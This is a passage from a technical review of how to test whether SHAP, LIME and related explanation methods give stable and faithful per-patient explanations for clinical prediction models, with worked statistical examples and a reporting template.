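Here *z* is an input with its prediction, and *X* and *X̂* are explanations from two methods. The function φ converts one explanation into a form comparable with the other, *d* is the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference the user will accept.

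Schuster and Boge add three requirements. The methods must have the same goal, which rules out comparing a global SHAP ranking with a local LIME explanation, as the hepatitis C study did. They must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, because otherwise agreement could be almost automatic. For example, if two methods each ranked oxygen saturation first for 80% of patients, they would agree on the top feature for at least 64% of patients even if their rankings were independent. Finally, each method must be stable on its own, because several methods may agree and all be wrong.

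The requirement that methods share a goal is hard to apply, because SHAP and LIME both aim to explain one prediction but can correctly give different values, as in the lactate example. If "the same goal" means estimating exactly the same quantity, such as Shapley values with the same background patients, then agreement mainly checks whether the methods calculated that quantity correctly, but it can't show whether the quantity was a good choice.

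Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods share a source of error, such as the unrealistic artificial records that LIME and Kernel SHAP both use. Take the earlier population in which half the patients have high creatinine and high urea and the rest have neither, and suppose a model predicts these risks:

| | Urea high | Urea normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Creatinine high** | 30% | 10% (no such patients) |
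| **Creatinine normal** | 60% (no such patients) | 10% |

For a patient with high urea and high creatinine, SHAP with independent filling gives urea +17.5 points and creatinine −7.5. A simple version of LIME, with two ranges per feature and equal weights, gives +35 and −15. Both methods rank urea first and agree on the signs. But creatinine is negative only because of the 60% prediction for patients who don't exist. Conditional filling excludes those patients and gives each feature +5.

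Two methods sometimes agree because their formulas are equivalent. For a linear model, SHAP with one reference patient and Integrated Gradients with the same patient as baseline both multiply each coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value, so the second explanation adds no evidence to the first.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are more independent. Suppose one of ten features is the most important for each patient, and each method finds it 70% of the time.

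| | Methods agree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features | 50% of patients | 98% of the time |
| Both methods make the same error for 20% of patients; other errors are independent | 81% of patients | 75% of the time |

In the second row, the methods agree more often, but their agreement is hardly better evidence than one method alone, so a high agreement rate can't show that explanations are correct. Schuster and Boge accept that agreement doesn't ensure correctness, and they leave future experiments to determine how closely their criteria track correctness.

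### Choosing a method after seeing its result

Agreement with a team's expectations is even weaker evidence if the team tries several methods and reports only one that agrees. Suppose the team expects lactate to be the most important feature, and each of five methods independently has a 30% chance of ranking it first. There is an 83% chance that at least one method will do so. If the team publishes only that explanation, readers will see a medically sensible result and won't know that other methods gave different ones.

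Searching for two methods that agree has the same problem. If six methods each picked a leading feature at random from ten, at least two would pick the same one 85% of the time.

The hepatitis C study's most prominent finding may partly result from this kind of selection. Alalawi singles out cholinesterase, an enzyme made by the liver, as the clearest case of agreement between SHAP and LIME on cirrhosis. It was in SHAP's top five for all five models and in LIME's for three. A random list of five features would include it 42% of the time, so about two of the five LIME lists should contain it by chance. Cholinesterase may still be a useful marker, since it falls as the liver fails, but the LIME results add little evidence that it is.

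A team can avoid the problem by choosing the method, its settings and the measure of agreement before looking at any explanations. If it runs other methods, it should report all of them, including those that disagree.

### What a clinician can infer

If two methods rank the same measurement first, a clinician has some reason to think the result isn't a quirk of one method. The evidence is stronger if the methods replace absent values differently, if each gives the same answer on a rerun, and if the same feature doesn't rank first for nearly every patient. The measurement is worth checking for errors, since the prediction may depend on it. But agreement doesn't make the predicted risk more likely to be correct, because two methods can both accurately explain a bad prediction. Methods that agree on the top feature can also disagree about the rest of the list, as the deterioration results show.

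A clinician can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is wrong, or whether either is. The hospital's data team can check whether both methods explained the same model, used the same scale and reference patients, and produce the same results when rerun. If these checks don't explain the difference, the clinician should treat the ranking of the features as unsettled. Averaging the two explanations wouldn't settle it, because the methods measure different things.

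Some disagreements matter less in practice than others. The clinician who worked with Brankovic and colleagues considered exact matches in rank uninformative because vital signs depend on one another. If one method ranked low oxygen saturation first and another ranked a high oxygen flow rate first, a doctor would examine the patient's breathing either way. But if one ranked oxygen saturation first and the other length of stay, the explanations would not make clear what to check, and the doctor would have to start from the patient's own observations.

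## Stable rankings for a cohort and unstable explanations for its patients

Clinical papers now often test their feature rankings by retraining the model on bootstrap samples and checking whether the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP value stay the same. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of second injuries after knee ligament surgery, does this 500 times and counts how often each feature ranks in the top three and top five. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* reports each feature's average rank and how much the rank varied. *Development and internal validation of a post-retrieval machine learning models*, on a complication of fertility treatment, grades stability over 1,000 samples but uses permutation importance, which doesn't give values for individual patients.

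Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, used stricter criteria for feature stability than most studies. Their data covered 206 children in three Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. Their best model was a support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients with a curved boundary. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 training patients and called a feature stable if it met three criteria.

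| Criterion | Required | Result for the five leading features |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by mean absolute SHAP value | Top ten in at least 90% of samples | Top five in 98–100% |
| Variation in that value between samples (standard deviation divided by mean) | Under 30% | 12–18% |
| Same direction, such as high values raising the risk | At least 85% of samples | 94–99% |

The five features were C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), lactate dehydrogenase (a marker of tissue damage), neutrophil percentage, the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, and respiratory distress. Each was missing from the top five in at most two of the 100 samples, so the top five consisted of these same features in at least 90 samples.

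The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers retrained the model on each sample or kept one model and recalculated the averages. With one model, the test would show only how much the averages depend on which children are included. Retraining seems more likely. With a fixed model, an average over 165 children would vary by 12% only if the standard deviation of their absolute SHAP values were about 1.5 times the mean. That would be surprising for respiratory distress, a yes-or-no feature that about half the children had.

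These results are good evidence that the model as a whole relies mainly on these five features and that their ranking is not an accident of one sample. A hospital could use this to decide which measurements it must collect. A failed check would also be useful, because researchers shouldn't base a medical theory on a top five that changes with every sample. But a stable rank doesn't show that a feature is a new finding. Marked respiratory distress, for example, is one of the reasons doctors give oxygen, so it would probably rank highly in any sample.

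Coppola and colleagues also present SHAP as an advance over studies that do not explain individual predictions in detail. The bootstrap provides no evidence that SHAP's explanations of individual predictions are stable.

### Reversing every sign without changing the average

Suppose a model gives creatinine these attributions for 100 patients, in percentage points, and retraining reverses them all.

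| | Patients 1–50 | Patients 51–100 | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| Retrained model | −2 | +2 | 2 |

The explanation for creatinine is reversed for all 100 patients, but its global importance is 2 under both models. The predicted risks can also stay the same. If urea contributes −2 wherever creatinine contributes +2, and +2 wherever creatinine contributes −2, the two contributions cancel for every patient under both models.

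Coppola and colleagues' direction criterion would detect this reversal if patients 1 to 50 were the ones with high creatinine, because high creatinine would raise the risk in one model and lower it in the other. But the criterion gives each feature a single direction for the whole cohort, so it can miss reversals in a minority of patients.

For example, suppose that in a cohort of 100 patients, creatinine always gets +6 for the 40 patients with the highest values and −6 for the 40 with the lowest. Of the 20 in between, ten get +4 and ten get −4, and half of the retrained models swap these two groups. The mean absolute value is 5.6 in every model, and high creatinine always raises the risk overall. If 5.6 is enough to rank among the top ten features, creatinine passes all three criteria with perfect scores, although for one patient in five its sign is positive in half of the models and negative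 in the other half.

Credit can also move between related features, as it did between creatinine and urea. Retraining might swap one child's attributions for neutrophil percentage and the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, from +9 and +3 to +3 and +9, while both features stay in the cohort's top five.

Adding up the signed values instead of the absolute ones doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* ranks features this way, on the hypothesis that a feature whose direction varies between patients may be unreliable. In the creatinine table the signed sum is zero for both models, so the reversal stays hidden. The sum can also give a low rank to features that work as they should. In a linear model with independent filling, if the explained patients are also the background data, every feature's signed SHAP values add up to zero, however important the feature is.

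### Larger cohorts have steadier averages

Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, applied a simpler version of the check to 101,766 hospital stays by people with diabetes. They retrained XGBoost on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded which ten of the 55 features had the largest mean absolute SHAP values each time. Several features made the top ten every time. The check didn't cover the size or direction of the attributions.

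A cohort this large makes the check easier to pass. When retraining changes a patient's attribution, part of the change is shared with other patients and part is specific to that patient. The patient-specific part mostly cancels out in an average. If it has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and is independent between patients, it moves the cohort average by at most about 0.4 points with 165 patients and 0.02 points with 101,766. Each patient's explanation still varies by the full 5 points. More training data should also make the model more stable, but top-ten frequencies don't measure how much individual explanations benefit.

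Salim and Ibrahim nevertheless say their approach identifies "patient-specific risk drivers" that support individualised decisions. SHAP produces a separate list for each patient, but their check didn't compare any patient's list between models. That comparison would have taken little extra work, since SHAP can be run on the same patients with each of the 100 models.

### Explaining patients left out of training

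Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing individual explanations in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*. They predicted improvement in daily activities, hip function and pain for 88 patients after hip fracture surgery. They divided the patients into five groups, trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on four of them, and explained predictions only for the patients in the fifth. They did this until each group had been left out once, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with a new division each time.

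Each patient therefore received ten explanations per type of model, all from models trained without that patient. Leaving the patient out matters in a small dataset because a flexible model can partly memorise its training patients, whereas clinicians will use it for new ones. The knee study explained models trained on its full dataset and warned that this made its results exploratory.

Chen and colleagues then averaged each patient's ten explanations, and they assessed stability only through the feature rankings in the 50 rounds of training. The spread of the ten values would have shown which patients had stable explanations. Suppose haemoglobin gets these attributions for two invented patients:

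| | Ten attributions | Average | Models in which haemoglobin favours recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +3 every time | +3 | 10 of 10 |
| Patient B | +9 five times, −3 five times | +3 | 5 of 10 |

The two patients would look identical on a chart of the averages, but for patient B, whether haemoglobin counts for or against recovery depends on which other patients were in the training data.

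Ten models give only a rough estimate of this variation, because they can easily miss an occasional sign flip. The models also weren't independent. Any two that left out the same patient shared about 81% of their training patients, so their explanations would probably differ less than those of models trained on entirely new patients.

Even the cohort rankings depended on the type of model. For daily activities, platelet count was in the top five in 90% of rounds with XGBoost but only 32% with the random forest. Five features picked at random from the 21 would include it 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that forests concentrate importance on one of several correlated features while boosting spreads it out. Caraker and colleagues, as described earlier, report the opposite, and the rankings alone can't show which account applies here.

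The pain results also show that a stable ranking is little evidence of a good model. Bone density, platelet count, sodium and age consistently led the rankings, but the models' areas under the curve were only 0.52 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses for larger studies.

### Removing up to 30% of the measurements

Rankings can also change because measurements are missing. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, tested this on 568 patients with blood in their urine, 201 of whom had bladder cancer. They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and compared their own model, CACTUS, with a random forest and several boosting methods. The published lists give these overlaps for CACTUS and LightGBM:

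| Patients | CACTUS: top-ten features kept after 30% deletion | LightGBM: top-ten features kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 568 | 9 | 6 |
| 438 men | 9 | 7 |
| 130 women | 7 | 6 |

Two random lists of ten from the dataset's 89 features would have about one feature in common, so both models did far better than chance. CACTUS may have an advantage partly because it is based on naive Bayes, which scores each feature separately, so losing some values of one biomarker need not shift importance to a related one. The order within the lists was less stable. For the whole group, CACTUS ranked visible or microscopic blood in the urine first with complete data and fifth with 30% of the data deleted.

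These scores measure each feature's importance to the whole model and aren't SHAP values. Missing values affect individual patients much more. When 30% of values are missing at random, a patient has a 34% chance (0.7³) of keeping all three of their own most important measurements. About two-thirds of patients therefore lose at least one, even though the cohort's list keeps nine of its ten features.

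A cohort's feature ranking can stay the same even when explanations for individual patients change. Suppose a hospital keeps the same linear model but replaces each missing value with the background average. Under independent filling, a replaced value gets an attribution of zero. If 30% of every feature's values are missing at random, every feature's mean absolute SHAP value falls by about 30% and the ranking stays the same. But if lactate adds 4 points of risk per mmol/L and the average is 2 mmol/L, the lactate attribution for a patient with a level of 6 mmol/L falls from +16 points to 0 when the result is missing.

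Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, found a similar pattern in data on 1,599 wines. They deleted 40% of the values and filled the gaps with averages. The order of the features stayed broadly similar, but filling the gaps this way drastically underestimated the importance of alcohol, the leading feature.

A method for filling in missing values can give good predictions without preserving the explanations. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the method with the lower prediction error didn't necessarily have the lower error in its Shapley values. They also found that running XGBoost directly on incomplete data could seriously distort the explanations, compared with filling the gaps before training.

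XGBoost handles a missing value by sending the record down a default branch learned in training. The earlier tree predicts a risk of 30% above a lactate threshold and 8% below it, with an average of 14.6%. If doctors order fewer lactate tests for healthier patients, the default may be the low-risk branch. A patient with high lactate whose result hasn't arrived would then get −6.6 points for lactate instead of +15.4. The explanation correctly describes the model, but a clinician could mistake it for a reassuring test result.

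Some models treat a missing result as information. In the readmission study, 83% of hospital stays had no result for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and Salim and Ibrahim coded these as "Unknown". An attribution for that category reflects the absence of a recorded test and is not direct evidence about the patient's blood sugar.

*Multiple imputation* shows the uncertainty by filling in each missing value several times with different plausible values. In Golchian and Wright's simulations, filling in missing values only once made confidence intervals for global SHAP importance too narrow, and in most cases only multiple imputation came close to the intended 95% coverage. They didn't test explanations for individuals, but a hospital could use the same approach for one patient. If half the plausible lactate values are above the tree's threshold, half the explanations give lactate +15.4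 points and half give −6.6. The average, +4.4, is wrong whichever side of the threshold the patient is on, so the display should show both possibilities until the laboratory result arrives.

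## How to test an explanation method over many patients

To estimate how many patients would get an unreliable explanation, a team has to test the explanations for a random sample of patients and count the failures. A stable cohort ranking of features doesn't show this. The statistics are simple, and most of the work is deciding, before seeing any results, what counts as a failure and which patients to sample.

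### The claim and the failure criterion

The team should first write down the claim it wants to support, including who the patients are, when the explanation appears and what clinicians will do with it. "Our SHAP explanations are stable" is too vague to test. A more testable claim might be "Among adults with suspected sepsis at this hospital, fewer than 5% have an explanation whose leading measurements change direction when the program runs again."

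The definition of failure depends on how the explanations will be used. If clinicians will check the three top-ranked measurements for errors, changes at the bottom of the list don't matter, but a developer looking for faults in the model may care about every feature. For the clinicians, the team could say that two explanations conflict if a feature in the top three of either one has the opposite sign in the other. To exclude harmless sign changes near zero, the team could also require the feature to contribute at least 2 percentage points in the explanation that ranks it in the top three.

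In the earlier sepsis example, run 2 conflicts with run 1 because creatinine goes from +4 to −2. Run 3 does not conflict with run 1, although much of the credit moves from age to lactate. A team that cared about such shifts would also need a rule about the size of changes.

The team also has to turn many comparisons into one verdict per patient. In the Dutch breast cancer study, a feature counted as inconsistent if it flipped even once in 100 runs, a rule that gets stricter with every extra run. Fixing the number of runs and the number of conflicts allowed avoids this. For example, the team could rerun each patient's explanation 20 times, compare each rerun with the explanation the clinician saw, and fail that explanation if two or more reruns conflict with it. An explanation would fail less than 2% of the time if each rerun had a 1% chance of conflicting with it, and 93% of the time if that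 chance were 20%.

The team should fix these rules before it sees any results. Vascotto and colleagues instead choose their threshold for a robust explanation from the results, at the first bend in the curve of how many records pass at each threshold. That may be reasonable for sorting records in one dataset. But if a hospital tested a method this way, the pass rate would be poor evidence of the method's reliability, because a worse method could end up with an easier threshold.

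### What a sample of patients establishes

Suppose a share *p* of the hospital's patients would fail the test. A randomly chosen patient then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If nobody in the sample fails, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

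| Patients tested, none failing | 95% upper bound on the share who would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that passes the test on one patient could still fail for 95% of patients. If it passes on every patient in a larger sample of *n*, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many patients.

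When the method fails for some patients, the upper bound on the failure rate comes from the binomial distribution. Three failures among 300 patients (1%) give an upper bound of 2.6%, and 24 failures (8%) give about 11%.

The bound applies only to the share of patients who would fail this test. A patient whose reruns conflict 5% of the time still passes the 20-run test about three times in four, so a pass doesn't mean the explanation never changes.

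### More runs or more patients

An average conflict rate of 8% could mean occasional conflicts for every patient or constant conflicts for 8% of them. The hospital could handle the first case by averaging a few runs for each patient. In the second case, most patients have no conflicts to fix, and averaging might not produce a stable ranking for the rest.

How precisely a team can estimate the average depends on how it spends its runs. With *n* patients and *m* comparisons for each, the variance of the estimate is

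*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*),

where *B* is the variance between patients' own conflict rates and *W* is the average variance within a patient. Extra runs reduce only the second term. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average for three ways of spending 5,000 comparisons.

| Design | Every patient conflicts 8% of the time | 8% of patients always conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comparisons on 1 patient | 0.4 points | 27 points |
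| 50 comparisons on each of 100 patients | 0.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 1 comparison on each of 5,000 patients | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

The design matters only if patients differ. If they do, the team that studied one patient will report a rate of either 0% or 100%, and its 5,000 comparisons will make that result look very precise. The team can't tell from its own data whether patients differ.

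Testing 5,000 patients once each gives the best estimate of the average conflict rate, but it can't show whether every patient has an 8% chance of conflict or the same 8% of patients always conflict. Two independent comparisons per patient can separate these situations. In the first, only 0.64% of patients will conflict both times, compared with 8% in the second. With 59 patients, the team could conclude that conflicts are concentrated if at least two patients conflict both times. That rule would be wrong about 5% of the time in either situation. Real data will usually fall between these extremes, and distinguishing milder differences takes more patients and more runs.

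### Choosing the patients

The bound holds only if patients are sampled at random from the group the claim covers. The team should draw patients first and then one record from each, taken at a moment when a clinician would see the explanation. A model that updates every hour may produce hundreds of records for one long stay. If 300 records come from 30 patients, and each patient's records all pass or fail together, a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 independent records would give. The sample should also exclude patients whose records the developers used for training.

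A stable explanation for a patient whom researchers chose to illustrate a paper sets no upper limit on the share of patients whose explanations are unstable, not even a limit of 95%. If the explanations of 99% of patients were unstable, researchers looking for a convincing example could still find one among the other 1%.

The team should sample from all patients who would get an explanation, regardless of what happened to them later. The Australian hospital study instead sampled only patients whose predictions were correct. The team should also report the patients for whom the explanation program crashed or timed out, because dropping 15 such patients from a sample of 300 could hide a failure rate of 5%.

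#### Rare groups and patients near a threshold

Suppose 12 of the 300 sampled patients are on dialysis and the explanation method fails for none of the 300. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for the whole population but 22% for dialysis patients. These bounds are compatible because, if dialysis patients made up 4% of the population, a 22% failure rate among them would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate.

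Lowering the bound for dialysis patients to 5% requires 59 of them. A simple random sample would need nearly 1,500 patients to include that many, so sampling the group separately takes fewer patients. If explanations fail for 6 of 59 dialysis patients and 5 of 241 others, the raw failure rate is 11 in 300, or 3.7%. The team then has to weight dialysis patients by their true share, 4%, which lowers the estimate to 2.4%. It should also report each group's rate, because a doctor on the dialysis unit needs to know that the rate there is 10%.

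Each additional group adds another chance of a misleading result. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5% in all of ten groups at once, a team needs, by a cautious calculation, 104 patients without a failure in each group, instead of the 59 needed for a single group. Choosing the groups in advance keeps their number down and prevents the team from reporting only the ones that did well.

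A test should also include a larger sample of patients close to a decision threshold, since an explanation is most likely to change what a clinician does when the prediction is borderline. But results from these patients can't be assumed to hold for others. On one of the credit datasets described earlier, SHAP explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

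For each patient, the team should test separately whether the explanation changes when they rerun the method, slightly alter the patient's record, or retrain the model, because each problem needs a different remedy. Using more samples can reduce variation between reruns, but not variation from retraining.

- For the rerun test, the team repeats the explanation with new random draws and leaves the record and the model alone. If the method is deterministic, the report should state that, and should not present a perfect score as a finding.
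- For the neighbour test, it varies the measurements within the laboratory's known error and uses the same random draws for every copy. Cases in which the predicted risk also changed substantially belong in a separate count.
- For the retraining test, it trains new models on bootstrap samples and explains the same record with the same background patients. Here too, it should report how far the predicted risk moved.

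If the software doesn't allow the team to fix the random draws, it should average several runs for each copy or model.

Running 20 comparisons in each test requires 60 explanations per patient, or 18,000 for 300 patients. Kernel SHAP took roughly ten seconds per explanation in the credit experiment. At ten seconds each, the 18,000 explanations would take 50 hours on one processor. TreeSHAP would usually be much faster.

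Retraining has a further limit, because all 300 patients share the same 20 models. If one retraining in 20 produces a model with very different explanations, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 will be like that, and testing more patients on the same models won't reveal it. The retrained models are a sample too, so the report should give their number next to the number of patients.

For each test, the team should then report how many patients had no conflicts, how many had explanations that failed, and how bad the worst cases were. The single worst score needs careful interpretation because it tends to get worse as the sample grows, but it is still informative. If 59 patients are chosen at random, the team can be 95% confident that the worst score among them is at least as bad as the cutoff for the worst 5% of the population. The team should also check the records of patients whose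 explanations failed, since these patients may share a condition or a missing measurement.

### Combining the tests into one score

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a ready-made set of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). Each score has the form

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after a small change. A score of 1 means nothing moved. The five versions change the measurements slightly, add a near-copy of an existing feature, use successive versions of the model, shift the population, or follow a record over time. Each varies one factor and holds the others fixed, as the protocol above does.

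An ERI score is hard to interpret without knowing the distance used to calculate it. If attributions move by an average of 5 percentage points, ERI is 1/6, or 0.17. If the same change is written as a probability of 0.05, ERI is 0.95. Normalised distances, some of which Sengupta and colleagues use in their benchmark, avoid this dependence on units but can discard useful information. For example, cosine distance treats an explanation as unchanged if every attribution doubles.

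Combining the versions can also hide a failure. Scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.76. Sengupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest score alongside the mean. A team that averages one version over patients has the same problem, so it would need to report the distribution of patients' scores as well.

Two versions need particular caution in a hospital. The version for shifted populations compares only the average explanation in each population, so opposite changes in different patients can cancel out. The version for records over time compares each explanation with the next, which could be useful for monitored patients. But when a patient suddenly deteriorates, the explanation should change, and this correct change would lower the score. Sengupta and colleagues accept that abrupt changes are appropriate when the underlying situation changes.

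The published results are a weak basis for choosing a method. The experiments used brain recordings, activity sensors, electricity demand and photographs, and none of the models predicted a patient's risk. The paper's own explanation method has no drift in the main results because the calculation sets it to zero. The same results include a drift of −0.29 for SHAP in one test, although the definition doesn't allow negative values. A hospital could still calculate the separate scores for its own patients, stating the distance and units.

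### Controls for stable but wrong explanations

Sengupta and colleagues tested a program like the one described earlier, which always gives the same explanation and so passes every stability test. It scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, but the features it selected were useless for prediction, with an *R*² of about zero. A gradient-based explanation scored only 0.21 for stability, but predictions from its features had an *R*² of 0.87.

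The team should therefore put a constant explanation through the whole protocol as a control and add at least one test of faithfulness. A simple test is to replace a patient's three top-ranked features with background values and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after replacing three other features chosen at random. The constant explanation may do fairly well here if the same few measurements matter for most patients, so the team should judge the real method by how much better it does. Replacing correlated features can create implausible records, a weakness this test shares with SHAP and LIME.

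Another control is to run Kernel SHAP on a linear model with independent filling, for which the team can calculate each SHAP value by hand. If Kernel SHAP doesn't recover those values, its settings or code are wrong. If it does, that is evidence that the software works, but not that its explanations of a more complicated model are reliable. If the hospital's model is tree-based, the team can also compare Kernel SHAP with interventional TreeSHAP on that model, using the same background patients for both.

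#### Consistency and sufficiency

Another way to test an explanation method is to compare patients with one another. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures for models that sort cases into classes, such as high and low risk.

*Consistency* is the probability that another patient with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Suppose 50 patients receive the explanation "lactate, age and creatinine raise the risk", and the model puts 40 of them in the high-risk class. Each of those 40 has the same prediction as 39 of the other 49 patients, and each of the remaining 10 has the same prediction as 9 of the other 49. Consistency averages 0.67 over all 50 patients, which suggests that the explanation leaves out something the model used.

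*Sufficiency* is the probability that another patient to whom the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if that patient received a different explanation. This works well for rules, because anyone can find the other patients who fit a rule such as "lactate above 4 and age above 70". When a list of SHAP values applies to another patient is much less clear, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider only consistency for feature-importance methods. *DISCRET* (2024), which applies both measures to models of treatment effects, likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that can produce rules.

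SHAP has perfect consistency in theory. Its attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two patients with identical attributions must have the same prediction. In practice almost no two patients have identical attributions, and the estimator counts a patient with no match as zero, so Dasgupta and colleagues got estimates between 0 and 0.03 on six datasets. Keeping only the signs of the top five features produced more matches and raised the estimates to 0.39 on a heart disease dataset and 0.89 on census data. These higher estimates describe a simplified version of the explanation, so the team should choose the simplification that clinicians will see.

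The number of patients needed grows with the number of different explanations. In one experiment, each explanation came from the decision tree that made the prediction, so the true consistency was 1. For the largest tree, with 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate took 4,300 records to reach 0.9. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that if every patient's explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a method with perfect consistency from one with a consistency of 0.5.

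Consistency scores should also be compared with the score of a constant explanation, which is the same for every patient. If 5% of patients are predicted to be high-risk, two patients chosen at random have the same predicted class 90.5% of the time. A constant explanation would therefore score 0.905, so a score of 0.91 for SHAP would be only slightly better.

Checking an explanation against similar patients also requires more data than is often available. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that the number of cases an auditor needs depends mainly on how small a region each explanation covers. If an explanation is meant to hold for the most similar 0.1% of patients, a hospital needs about 3,000 other patients for a 95% chance of finding one to check it against. The paper adds that passing such an audit isn't enough to justify trust in an explanation.

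### Certificates for one patient

Some methods provide a statistical guarantee for a single explanation. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), Jin, Xue and colleagues keep an input's most important features, blank out the rest and record the predicted class. They then restore a few of the blanked features at random and check whether the class changes. The *stability rate* is the share of these additions that leave the class unchanged. In one of their examples, an image model recognised a sea turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME had selected, but switched to "coral reef" when the researchers restored three more parts.

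If none of 59 random additions to an input changes its class, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all possible additions would. The same formula applies to a sample of patients, so the two results are easy to confuse. Here the 59 samples are altered versions of one input, so the guarantee covers that input's explanation but not the next patient's.

A hospital could issue a certificate for every patient in a test sample, but some certificates may be wrong. With 300 patients and 95% confidence for each, as many as 15 incorrect certificates would be unsurprising. Sampling 170 additions per patient instead of 59 would limit the chance of any incorrect certificate to 5%. For a clinical model with 30 features, sampling may be unnecessary. If the explanation keeps three features, there are only 3,304 ways to restore up to three of the others, and a program can try them all.

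The certificate also differs from the sign-flip test in that it checks whether the leading features are enough to keep the predicted class unchanged, and it ignores the signs and sizes of the attributions. Creatinine's attribution could go from +4 to −4 on a rerun without affecting the certificate, as long as the leading features stayed the same.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on photographs and tweets. LIME and SHAP did better than gradient-based methods on the photographs. The method could give misleadingly good results on a risk model. If only 5% of patients cross the high-risk threshold, a record with most of its features blanked may count as low-risk whichever features the team restores, and the certificate would then reflect how rare high-risk predictions are.

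### Checking general statements about the model

Clinicians who see several explanations will start to form rules, such as "a lactate above 4 adds a lot of risk". ExSum, the framework from Zhou and colleagues, tests whether such rules hold for other cases. It gives each rule three scores:

- *Coverage* is the share of all attributions to which the rule applies.
- *Validity* is how often the attribution falls in the range the rule predicts.
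- *Sharpness* is high when few attributions in general fall in that range, so that the rule makes a specific prediction.

Suppose a team explains a model's predictions for 300 patients with 30 features each, which gives 9,000 attributions. Its rule is that a lactate above 4 mmol/L contributes between +5 and +20 points. The rule applies to 45 patients, so it covers 45 of the 9,000 attributions, and coverage is 0.5%. The attribution is in the range for 36 of those 45 patients, so validity is 80%. Only 2% of all attributions are in the range, so sharpness is 98%. The team could raise validity by widening the range to between −5 and +40, but nearly every attribution would then fit and the rule would be of little use.

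Zhou and colleagues used these scores to test what people can learn from a few explanations. They derived rules about positive words and common words such as "the" from 1, 10 or 30 film reviews, then tested the rules on 1,910 other reviews. Rules from a single randomly chosen review varied widely and were often wrong. With ten reviews, only one of the combinations they tried exceeded 80% validity. Deriving a separate rule for each word from thirty reviews produced more than 500 rules, which fitted those reviews perfectly but did much worse on new ones.

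They then wrote nine rules from 300 reviews, which took about three hours. Using more examples made the rules dependable, with validity falling only from 90.7% to 89.4% on new reviews. But the ranges were so wide that a random attribution would have fallen inside them about three-quarters of the time.

A hospital could use ExSum to check the statements in its training material for clinicians. It should write the rules from one group of patients and score them on another, as Zhou and colleagues did. A rule's high validity doesn't show that the underlying explanations are stable or faithful, because a method that gave every patient the same explanation would also produce perfectly valid rules.

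### New hospitals and updated models

A test result may not hold if the population, model, settings or background patients change. Dasgupta and colleagues split a census dataset into two groups with different shares of high earners, and the consistency of all four explanation methods they tested differed between the groups. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with rules, was the most consistent in one group, scoring 0.93, while SHAP was the most consistent in the other, scoring 0.89. A hospital that copied another's choice of method could therefore pick the wrong one for its own patients.

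A new hospital can roughly forecast its own failure rate by reweighting the old results to match its mix of patients. In the dialysis example, the overall failure rate would rise from 2.4% to 3.7% if dialysis patients made up 20% of the population instead of 4%. But this assumes that each group's failure rate stays the same. Different laboratories, treatment habits and patterns of missing tests could change those rates, so the hospital still needs its own test of the method, which the forecast can help plan.

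After a model update, the team should repeat the protocol on a new random sample of patients, because developers may have used the earlier results to adjust the new version. The team should also use both versions to generate explanations for some patients from the earlier sample, to show clinicians how much the explanations they are used to will change. Even if the model is the same, the team should retest when the background patients or explanation software change.

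### A reporting template

The entries below are for an invented neural network that predicts death in hospital. All upper bounds are at 95% confidence and apply to each group separately.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 5% of adults with suspected sepsis, whether or not they are on dialysis, have an explanation that fails the rerun test |
| Intended use | Clinicians check the three leading measurements for errors; they do not use the list to choose treatment |
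| Model and method | Model version 2.1 with 30 features; Kernel SHAP with 2,000 subsets and 200 stored background patients; attributions in percentage points |
| Conflict between two explanations | A top-three feature in either one has the opposite sign in the other and contributes at least 2 points where it ranks in the top three |
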